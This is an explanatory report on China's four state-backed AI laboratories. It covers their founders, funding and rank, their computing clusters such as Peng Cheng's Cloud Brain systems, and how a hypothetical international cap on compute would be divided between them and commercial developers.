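# State-backed AI laboratories and the division of China's computing power under a cap

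## What are the state-backed laboratories, and what would a cap on compute limit?

Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are Chinese research bodies that use public money to develop artificial intelligence for national goals. They need the same specialised chips as the companies behind China's best-known AI models, and the most advanced of those chips are scarce in China. An international agreement to cap the country's computing power for AI would set a fixed limit on the total, and the Chinese government would then have to divide the permitted amount between its own laboratories and companies. No such agreement exists, but Chinese officials already face a similar choice whenever chips run short.

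### The four laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in 2018 and works on communications networks, cyber security and AI. It runs Pengcheng Cloud Brain, a computing system whose second generation uses Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2021 the laboratory worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, one of the first very large Chinese language models (programs that learn from text and can produce it).

Zhejiang's provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the e-commerce group Alibaba. Most of the lab's work is on "intelligent computing", the hardware and software used to run AI and scientific research, including satellites that process data in orbit.

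The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020. Its researchers publish the InternLM family of language models, which anyone can download, and maintain OpenCompass, a set of tests for comparing models from different developers.

BAAI, which opened in Beijing in 2018, drew wide attention in 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its later work includes open models for text search and robotics, and software that lets the same AI program run on chips from different makers.

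### Who else wants the chips

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, train their own models and also rent out computing power as cloud providers. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete with them on models. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, which it sells to other organisations and uses to train its own Pangu models. The three big telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run data centres across the country. Universities need computing power for research, and ministries, city governments and the military need it for their own systems.

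Many of these claimants are partly state and partly commercial. The central government controls the three telecom operators, but they also have shareholders and sell cloud services. Alibaba, a private company, is a founder of Zhejiang Lab, and Huawei, also private, supplies the chips for Peng Cheng's main cluster. State investment funds hold shares in some of the model start-ups, and local governments have paid for computing centres whose customers include private firms. Laboratories can also rent capacity from commercial clouds.

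Purpose distinguishes the state-backed laboratories from commercial developers better than ownership does. A commercial developer is a company that trains AI models for the market, whether or not the state holds shares in it. The four laboratories may license their work or collaborate with companies, but they do not exist to sell models. The distinction matters when dividing chips because an official who favours "the state" could send them to a laboratory, a telecom operator's cloud or a start-up with investment from a government fund, and the results would differ.

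### Compute and how to measure it

"Compute" means both the capacity to carry out calculations and the number of calculations a task needs. Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series that perform many simple calculations at once.

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. They measure speed in operations per second (FLOPS). One exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18, or a billion billion, operations per second. An H200 has a nominal speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a thousand of them make up roughly one EFLOPS.

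That figure changes with the precision of the numbers. The same H200 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and less than a tenth as fast with the 64-bit numbers that physicists and weather forecasters often need. A single cluster could therefore be accurately rated at 1 EFLOPS, 2 EFLOPS or 0.07 EFLOPS. Figures for two clusters are comparable only at the same precision, and Chinese announcements do not always state the precision. These are also peak speeds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and utilisation, the share of nominal capacity that does useful work, is often below half in a large training run.

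Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters as it processes a huge body of data, usually on thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests, and developers can spread this work over many data centres.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text this gives:

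6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster with a nominal speed of 1 EFLOPS, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about 174 days for that run. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Handling 30 trillion tokens sent and received by users would take as much compute as training the model. A popular model can reach such volumes, so a company with many customers has to choose between serving them and training a successor, even when no agreement limits its chips.

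### Three things a cap could limit

A cap on chips held would limit the number of accelerators in a country, or their combined capacity. The government would have to divide this national allowance among its users. Because chips differ in speed, the parties would have to convert them into a common unit, typically the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but less memory. They would also have to decide which chips belong to which country. Chinese companies rent accelerators in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A treaty that counted only chips on Chinese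 soil would miss the rentals, and the smuggled chips would be hard to find.

A cap on cluster size would limit how many chips may work together in one place. It would make large training runs difficult but would not limit a country's total number of chips, so a country could own any number of small clusters and use them for inference. Developers could get around the cap through distributed training, in which several sites share a run over a network, although slower connections between sites make this less efficient.

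The remaining option is to cap the training run itself, so that no developer could use more than a given number of operations to train one model. The limit would be the same for a laboratory and a company, however many chips each had. An organisation with more chips could still carry out more runs below the limit and serve more users.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would limit both clusters and training runs in order to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Member states would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and provide 0.016 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about thirty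 years for the 6 × 10^24 FLOP run. The limit is therefore low enough to keep serious training out of unmonitored buildings, though a university group or a small firm could still work freely below it.

Larger clusters would remain legal in monitored facilities, where inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Two further thresholds apply to the total FLOP of a training run, and member states could adjust them during or after negotiations. The draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with the same compute. The design does not require a fixed national stock of chips. If China joined such an agreement, Beijing would mainly have to decide who gets space in the monitored facilities and who may carry out the largest permitted runs.

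*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records a disagreement over whether to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, or to include later refinement and inference as well. The choice matters more as developers put more compute into those later stages. The review describes training compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous, and notes that it is easier to monitor than the number of parameters. Some laws already use it this way. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, but does not forbid them to exceed that threshold. Proposed international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

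### Whether a cap exists, and what Washington and Beijing have discussed

China faces American export controls, but no international agreement caps its compute in any of these ways. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry called the rules on remote access an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

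Export controls reduce the supply of foreign chips but don't limit how many chips China may make or own, as a cap would. Chinese developers are already moving towards domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. An agreed cap would have to cover these chips too, so Beijing would have to accept a limit on its own factories. That is a much larger concession than putting up with American rules that it rejects.

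Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested at the time that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it (华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

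The two sides later set the date for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether the delegations met that day. The topics known beforehand were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of sharing methods for testing AI systems and of a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published three days before the planned session, Gilad Abiri proposed also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. None of these accounts mentions limits on compute. The delegations could have discussed them in private, but neither government has said so.

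Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it concerns the use of AI rather than the hardware behind it. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the US is unlikely to propose a cap while he holds that view.

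Specialists who follow the talks expect little more than a system for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even for this, each government would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. A compute cap would require more than this, because each side would have to let the other check how many chips it owns, where they are and what they are used for. It would have to do so at a time when, in McGuire's view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

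## Who founded, directs and pays for the four laboratories?

City and provincial governments founded all four laboratories, which differ in rank. Peng Cheng is a national laboratory, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory probably is too. Zhejiang Lab appears to rank one level lower, while BAAI is a legally private institute with close ties to the city of Beijing. These differences affect who could direct chips to each laboratory.

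### National laboratories and the ranks below them

China's national laboratories (国家实验室) work on problems that the central leadership considers strategic, in fields such as communications, energy and medicine. The present system dates from around 2020, when the government began setting up a new group of them. It has not published a full list, so outsiders have to work out a laboratory's rank from local government reports and the laboratory's description of itself.

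A national laboratory can have bases (基地), which are existing institutions that take on part of its work but remain under their own province or city. National key laboratories (全国重点实验室) are smaller and far more numerous, and most belong to a university, a research institute or a company. Provinces and cities also run their own laboratories, often in the hope that the central government will promote them.

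A "new-type research and development institution" is a public research body with more freedom than a traditional institute over hiring, funding and work with companies. Both national laboratories and city institutes with no national rank can be new-type institutions.

The revised Science and Technology Progress Law, in force since January 2022, counts national laboratories among the country's "strategic science and technology forces", along with leading research universities and leading technology companies. A national laboratory can therefore cite its strategic role when it asks for resources, but so can a company such as Huawei.

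In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose tasks include planning the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles the commission's daily work.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng in 2018 as a new-type research and development institution, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. One of its official names, Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology, still reflects that origin. The laboratory now describes itself as approved by the central authorities, with a mission in network communications, and Guangdong's government counts it as one of two national laboratories in the province.

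Its director, Gao Wen, is a Peking University computer scientist known for his work on video compression. He has held the post since at least 2019. In October 2018 he lectured the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, at a study session on AI.

According to MERICS, about 410 scientists at Peng Cheng Laboratory work in fields that the state calls frontier or strategic, a figure that does not cover the whole staff. Huawei and Baidu have both trained language models on the laboratory's computing system. Its university partners include the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with which it runs joint doctoral programmes (Chai, 2023, *HKUST, Pengcheng Laboratory join hands for PhD programs*). MERICS counted 556 AI papers that Peng Cheng researchers wrote with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

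Peng Cheng's annual budget is not public. The nearest official figure is in the 2026 budget of Shenzhen's science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局), which allocates 5.31 billion yuan, or about $750 million, to laboratories and other research platforms. That is more than half of the bureau's total budget of 9.92 billion yuan, which is 12.2 per cent larger than a year earlier. Peng Cheng shares the 5.31 billion yuan with provincial and municipal laboratories, a quantum science centre and pilot plants for new products. The bureau does not give each recipient's share.

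Peng Cheng's income could also be higher than 5.31 billion yuan, because the bureau leaves secret projects out of its published list and other departments pay for some things. For example, Shenzhen's public works office was the client for the laboratory's new campus, according to *Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shibilong Park Phase I*, a page by the project's architects, SmithGroup. Central funding would probably also reach the laboratory by another route, since the bureau's budget includes only 60 million yuan from higher levels of government.

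The bureau's goals for 2026 include building up "the national laboratory" and getting more original results from it in fields such as 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The bureau doesn't name the laboratory, but the description fits Peng Cheng. Although the laboratory has national rank, Shenzhen evidently still regards it as partly the city's responsibility.

### Zhejiang Lab

The founders of Zhejiang Lab called their arrangement "one body, two cores, many points". The body is the laboratory, an independent legal entity. The two cores are Zhejiang University and Alibaba, and the many points are other institutes and firms that join for particular projects.

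Zhu Shiqiang, an engineer from Zhejiang University, directed the laboratory in its early years. His successor, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Wang knows how to run very large computing systems, and he gives the laboratory a personal link to a company with which it might have to compete for chips. The province, not Alibaba, leads the laboratory and sets its mission.

The laboratory presents itself as Zhejiang's contribution to the country's strategic research. It began as a provincial laboratory, but Zhejiang officials have since described it as part of the national laboratory system, which most likely means it is a base of a national laboratory. If so, it may carry out national tasks while the province keeps control of its staff and most of its money. Its annual budget is unconfirmed.

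### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's government launched the laboratory in July 2020 at the city's annual World AI Conference. Tang Xiao'ou, a founder of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, led it until his death in December 2023. Zhou Bowen, a Tsinghua University professor who had worked for IBM and the online retailer JD.com, succeeded him.

The laboratory calls itself a new-type research institution and says it works on basic theory and key technologies to support China's AI industry. It developed the first InternLM model in 2023 with SenseTime, Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The laboratory also tests AI models for safety, which could give it a separate reason to ask for compute.

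The Shanghai AI Laboratory's rank is harder to establish than Peng Cheng's. Shanghai officials refer to three national laboratories in the city: Zhangjiang, Lingang and Pujiang. Pujiang Laboratory is another name for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its internet domain, pjlab, is short for that name. The laboratory also describes its aims with the phrase "breakthrough, leading and platform-type", which Peng Cheng uses too and which is a stock description of national laboratories in central documents. It is therefore probably a national laboratory, although it does not use the title in its public profile.

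There is no confirmed figure for the laboratory's annual budget. The laboratory also operates through a legal entity called the Shanghai AI Innovation Centre, so payments in the city's accounts may not appear under its better-known name.

### Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The city of Beijing set up BAAI in November 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its early partners included Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu and ByteDance. It first aimed to attract researchers, open joint laboratories with companies and universities, and build shared platforms for AI developers, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019).

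In a rare figure for BAAI's spending, Xinhua also reported that the academy planned to support 100 AI scientists a year until 2021 and pay each more than 500,000 yuan annually. For 100 people, that comes to at least 50 million yuan a year, about $7.5 million at the time. Wang Zhongyuan now heads the academy, which has moved from supporting individual researchers towards building its own models and software.

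BAAI calls itself a private non-profit institution. Legally, it is a private non-enterprise unit (民办非企业单位), a Chinese category for non-profit bodies outside the government that provide a public service. An organisation can be private in this sense even if most of its funding is public.

The 2026 budget of 北京市科学技术委员会, Beijing's science and technology commission, is consistent with that status, since BAAI is not among the 19 subordinate units it lists. But the commission is responsible for setting up, managing and serving the city's new-type research and development institutions, including BAAI. The city can therefore influence BAAI through grants and agreements.

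The commission's budget for 2026 is 10.34 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), 8.9 per cent more than in 2025. The commission attributes the increase partly to greater support for new-type institutions. It does not state how much BAAI will receive, and many other institutes draw on the same budget.

### Ties to national programmes

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and called for more supercomputers and cloud centres to support research. Local governments responded quickly. Zhejiang Lab opened within two months, and Peng Cheng and BAAI followed in 2018.

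The Ministry of Science and Technology turned part of the plan into a research programme called the New Generation AI project, one of a set of major national projects that run to 2030. Universities, public laboratories and companies can apply for such projects. Companies have been part of the national effort from the start. In 2017, before three of the four laboratories existed, the ministry asked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to build national AI platforms.

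Chinese leaders often describe this way of working as a "new-style whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制). The state chooses a technology it considers critical and brings laboratories, universities and companies together to work on it. The system is called "new-style" because companies and markets are supposed to have a large part in it, unlike in the planned economy of Mao's time. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should use the system to become self-reliant in AI.

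Local officials have taken up the idea but have not made it a rule that public laboratories come first. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission promises to use the whole-of-nation system to solve key technical problems, but it also wants markets to play the decisive role in allocating resources. Its Shenzhen counterpart has set aside 2.84 billion yuan for applied research and wants leading companies to direct much of it. It also plans a "campaign" to build a domestic ecosystem for AI computing, meaning Chinese chips and the software that runs on them. Its stated goals do not include a rule for dividing the resulting capacity between Peng Cheng and the city's companies.

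The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. For compute, it calls for very large clusters, a national network that connects computing centres, and cloud services that are cheap and easy to use. These measures would help both public researchers and companies that rent capacity, but the initiative reserves no fixed amount for either group.

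In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. They call for an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, for stronger national research institutions, and for AI to change how scientists do research. A laboratory could cite these recommendations when requesting more chips, but they don't guarantee it a share of the country's compute. Shenzhen's bureau is writing its own science plan for the same period, and such local plans may be more specific.

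### The US Entity List and military links

The Entity List is a register of organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods covered by US export rules needs a licence.

Peng Cheng has been on the Entity List since 6 January 2025, under the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rule *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The bureau gave one set of reasons for listing Peng Cheng and six other Chinese bodies, including institutes for optics and precision instruments. It accused the group of seeking American goods for China's military modernisation and linked it to hypersonic weapons and to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The rule does not make clear which accusations apply to Peng Cheng, so it is weak evidence that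 the laboratory worked on hypersonic weapons.

MERICS gives more specific grounds for concern. Peng Cheng has one of China's most advanced cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising cyberattacks and defence. MERICS reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is believed to use it to rehearse offensive operations, but does not say who believes this. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist behind both the range and China's internet censorship system, has called for AI to make cyberattacks more effective and harder to detect. His views make military use of the range more plausible but do not prove it.

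The laboratory is also linked to the defence sector through its main university partner at the outset, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The institute has long trained engineers for China's defence industry, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020.

BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The accusation here is closer to the academy's own field. The bureau stated that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence. The two have addresses on the same floor of the same building. The bureau did not say which of them made the chips or which models it meant, and it published no supporting evidence in the rule.

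The academy immediately said it was shocked that the United States had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It called the decision a mistake and demanded its withdrawal, Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. It also pointed out that its research is publicly available and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety, Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*. This openness counts against the idea of a mainly secret programme, but it does not rule out military use, since the PLA can download an open model as easily as anyone else.

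Neither rule names Zhejiang Lab or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The United States revises the list often, so either laboratory could still be under restrictions.

The bureau reviews licence applications for Peng Cheng and BAAI with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them. BAAI's listing also covers certain goods that foreign manufacturers make with American technology. Both laboratories are therefore unlikely to receive the H200s that Washington allows other Chinese buyers to import.

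Beijing could not easily get around this by moving chips between organisations. The licence requirement applies to transfers inside China as well as exports, so a company that imported H200s would need American permission to hand them to Peng Cheng. The Chinese government might ignore that rule, but the company could then lose its access to American chips. Chinese-made accelerators are the safer choice for a listed laboratory, and Peng Cheng already relies on Huawei's.

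### Which level of government could direct compute to each laboratory

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry, already approves imports of advanced chips case by case. Under a cap, the central government would also have to divide the whole national allowance, including Chinese-made chips. Cities and provinces could still pay for hardware or reserve space in local computing centres, but only within the limits Beijing set for them.

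Peng Cheng has the clearest claim to an allocation directly from the central government. The Central Science and Technology Commission could give it a national task, and the NDRC could assign the chips needed for that task. Shenzhen could add capacity from its own share. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be in a similar position if it is indeed a national laboratory, but otherwise it would depend mainly on the city.

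Under a cap, Zhejiang Lab would have to seek computing power first from the province, unless it received chips for work on behalf of a national laboratory. Zhejiang's government would face a difficult choice between supplying the laboratory and supporting Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both based in Hangzhou and whose success is in the province's interest. Alibaba could also rent capacity to the laboratory, but it would then have fewer chips for its own models.

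Of the four laboratories, BAAI has the least direct route to computing power. Beijing's city government could include compute in a grant or buy BAAI time in a public computing centre, and a ministry could supply some through a research project. But Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot, Zhipu and the country's two best-known universities are also in Beijing, and they could ask the city for compute too.

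## How much compute do the laboratories have, and who uses it?

Of the four laboratories, only Peng Cheng has confirmed capacity figures for large clusters on the ground. Its newest cluster, Cloud Brain III, was running at least in part by June 2026. At its full announced size, it would provide less than 1 per cent of China's present AI computing capacity. Zhejiang Lab has a small, well-documented system in orbit, but there are no confirmed figures for its clusters on the ground or for those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI.

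Chinese announcements usually give capacity in petaflops. A thousand petaflops make one EFLOPS, and a thousand teraflops make one petaflop.

| System | Chips | Nominal capacity | Precision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Cheng: Cloud Brain I | Nvidia | 0.12 EFLOPS | Not stated | Built in 2019; present use unconfirmed |
| Peng Cheng: Cloud Brain II | Huawei Ascend 910 | More than 1 EFLOPS | Probably 16-bit | Built in 2019–2020; running |
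| Peng Cheng: Cloud Brain III | Huawei Ascend 910C | Up to 16 EFLOPS announced | Probably 16-bit | Partly or fully running by June 2026; size unconfirmed |
| Zhejiang Lab: first 12 satellites | Unconfirmed | 0.005 EFLOPS | Not stated | In orbit since May 2025 |
| Zhejiang Lab: full constellation | Unconfirmed | 1 EFLOPS (a later report gives 100) | Possibly 8-bit | Planned for 2032 |
| Zhejiang Lab: ground clusters | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – | – |
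| Shanghai AI Laboratory: own clusters | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – | Shared platform launched in March 2026 |
| BAAI: own clusters | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – | – |

### Peng Cheng's three Cloud Brains

Peng Cheng built the first Cloud Brain in 2019 with Nvidia chips. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, put its capacity at 120 petaflops, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*.

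The laboratory turned to Huawei for Cloud Brain II. The two launched its first phase in late 2019 and planned to reach 1,000 petaflops the following year, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. The launch announcement also mentions a capacity of 100 petaflops, but it is unclear whether this figure refers to the first phase or the older Nvidia system. In September 2020 the project moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, where it covers 3,011 square metres, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Gao later said the 2020 version had more than 1,000 petaflops.

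That figure is probably for 16-bit numbers, because Cloud Brain II uses Huawei's Atlas 900 cluster, which Huawei rated at 256 to 1,024 petaflops at that precision. The Ascend 910 chip was rated at 256 teraflops at launch, so the full system would need about 4,000 chips and, on paper, equal roughly 1,000 Nvidia H200s.

Gao announced Cloud Brain III in November 2023 at a forum at Peking University. According to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023), it would use the new Ascend 910C chip and have up to 16,000 petaflops, which Gao thought would probably make it the largest AI computing platform in the world. The laboratory expected to open it around the end of 2024 or the beginning of 2025.

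Huawei now sells the 910C in a system of 384 cards, each with a top speed of 800 teraflops, for a total of about 307 petaflops, according to Huanqiu's *深耕根技术 跃升智能化* (2026). At that speed, Cloud Brain III's 16,000 petaflops would take 20,000 cards, or about 52 of these systems. Neither Gao nor Huanqiu states the numerical precision, but 800 teraflops is the 910C's usual 16-bit rating. If Gao also meant 16-bit numbers, Cloud Brain III would equal roughly 16,000 H200s, or about 8,000 if he meant 8-bit numbers.

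The best evidence that at least part of Cloud Brain III is installed and working comes from a storage test. Huawei (2026) announced in June that the system had taken first place in the IO500, a ranking of how quickly large computers read and write data. Huawei's storage equipment, connected to 664 compute nodes (the individual computers in a cluster), scored 2.8 times the previous record. The result doesn't show the cluster's total size, because Huawei did not give the number of accelerators in each node and a storage test need not use the whole cluster. Huawei also did not say whether researchers were already training models on it.

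Cloud Brain III may not have reached its full size by early 2026. In March, Shenzhen switched on an 11,000-petaflop cluster, which brought a city project to 14,000 petaflops. Local newspapers called the cluster the country's first with 10,000 Ascend 910C cards, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026). If they were right and the cluster is separate from Cloud Brain III, Peng Cheng's machine had fewer than 10,000 cards at the time, or less than 8 EFLOPS.

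The two seem more likely to be separate clusters, because the Global Times article does not mention Peng Cheng and describes a commercially run service for companies that need computing power. But they could be the same machine or share some hardware, since both are in Shenzhen, use the 910C and are similar in size. Chinese newspapers also use the word "first" loosely, so the ceiling of 8 EFLOPS is weak, and the laboratory may have added cards since March.

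The gap between 1 and 16 EFLOPS matters a great deal for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, Cloud Brain III at full size could finish in 11 days the 6 × 10^24 FLOP run that would take a 1-EFLOPS cluster about 174. It could complete a run of 10^26 operations, more than sixteen times larger, in about six months:

10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 181 days

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, sets a similar dividing line. Training a large general-purpose model from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 cards with a capacity measured in EFLOPS, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Centres with a few hundred petaflops can train models with up to about 10 billion parameters, or run finished ones. Cloud Brain II, with about 4,000 older chips, falls short of the 10,000-card standard.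 Cloud Brain III would meet it if Peng Cheng has installed at least half the planned cards.

Shenzhen also has a supercomputer called LineShine, which does not belong to Peng Cheng. The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which houses the machine, designed and built it with a company called Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center and other partners, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). TOP500 (2026) ranked it the world's fastest supercomputer in June. Its nominal speed with 16-bit numbers is about 11 EFLOPS, so including it by mistake would greatly inflate the laboratory's total.

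### Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI

Zhu (2026) reported in *Shanghai's AI Computing Power Hits 120,000P* that Shanghai, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory is based, had more than 120 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in January 2026. This total includes commercial data centres, and how much of it the laboratory owns or rents is unconfirmed.

In March 2026 the laboratory and several partners launched a platform that manages computing capacity from different sources through one system, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026). The platform is meant to make scattered machines easier for scientists to use. The launch report omits the platform's capacity and the machines' owners, so the inventory remains incomplete.

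BAAI is in a similar position in Beijing. The city's public AI computing platform passed 10 EFLOPS in March 2025, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). It is meant for organisations that train and run models with around a trillion parameters. BAAI would be a natural user, but there is no confirmation that it has an allocation. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes another possible source, a city partnership scheme in which Beijing expects capable companies to share computing power with others.

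A laboratory that relies on such arrangements can train large models without owning many chips, so an inventory of its hardware is an incomplete guide to what it can do. The laboratory could also lose access quickly if the owner needed the chips for something else.

### Zhejiang Lab's satellites

Zhejiang Lab leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that carry AI chips. Most satellites send raw images to the ground for analysis, but limited radio capacity makes much of the data arrive late or go unused. A satellite with a computer on board can analyze an image in orbit and send down only the result, such as the location of a fire.

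The first 12 satellites went up in May 2025. Together they can perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, according to the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*. That is about as much as five H200s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, or two or three if it refers to 8-bit numbers. The satellites have run 20 AI models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters and analyses images of the Earth. The laboratory wants about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032.

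Reports disagree on the capacity of the finished constellation. Xinhua's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) gives 1,000 peta operations per second. The word "operations" without "floating-point" often indicates 8-bit whole numbers, which are common in chips that only run trained models. At that precision, the constellation would equal around 500 H200s. The Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough*, published nine months later, gives 100 quintillion operations per second, which is a hundred times as much and would equal about 50,000 H200s.

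The lower figure is more believable. It requires each of the 1,000 satellites to be a little more than twice as fast as those in orbit now. The higher figure requires the equivalent of 50 H200s on every satellite, which would use about 35 kilowatts for the chips alone. The higher figure may be a translation error. In Chinese, 1,000 peta operations is 百亿亿次, literally "a hundred hundred-million hundred-millions", which a translator could easily turn into "100 quintillion" instead of one quintillion.

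Even with chips equivalent to 500 H200s, the constellation would be no use for training a large model, because the chips would be on separate satellites with slow links between them. The project had connected six satellites by February 2026. Zhejiang Lab's ability to train models depends on its computers in Hangzhou and any capacity it rents.

### Computing that the laboratories run for others

From the start, Peng Cheng has treated Cloud Brain as a service for other researchers as well as its own. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020) described the laboratory's aim as supplying computing power, data and models to the AI community. By February 2026 Cloud Brain II was serving tens of thousands of researchers, according to the People's Daily article *中国の知能演算能力は世界トップレベル*, which AFPBB News published in Japanese.

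Cloud Brain II has many users for a system of its size. If 20,000 people shared it equally and all used it at once, each would have about 50 teraflops, a twentieth of an H200. In practice people take turns, and a few big projects probably use much of the capacity. There is no confirmed breakdown of use by laboratory staff, universities and companies, or by training and inference, so it is impossible to say how much of Cloud Brain is available for Peng Cheng's own models.

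Peng Cheng also leads the China Computing Net (C2NET, 中国算力网), which it develops with Huawei. C2NET is meant to link AI computing centres, ordinary data centres and supercomputers like an electricity grid. Users would submit a job and pay for it, and the network would find suitable chips somewhere in the country. It can combine different types of chips, which MERICS considers useful when export controls make the best ones scarce. It now connects centres in more than 20 cities.

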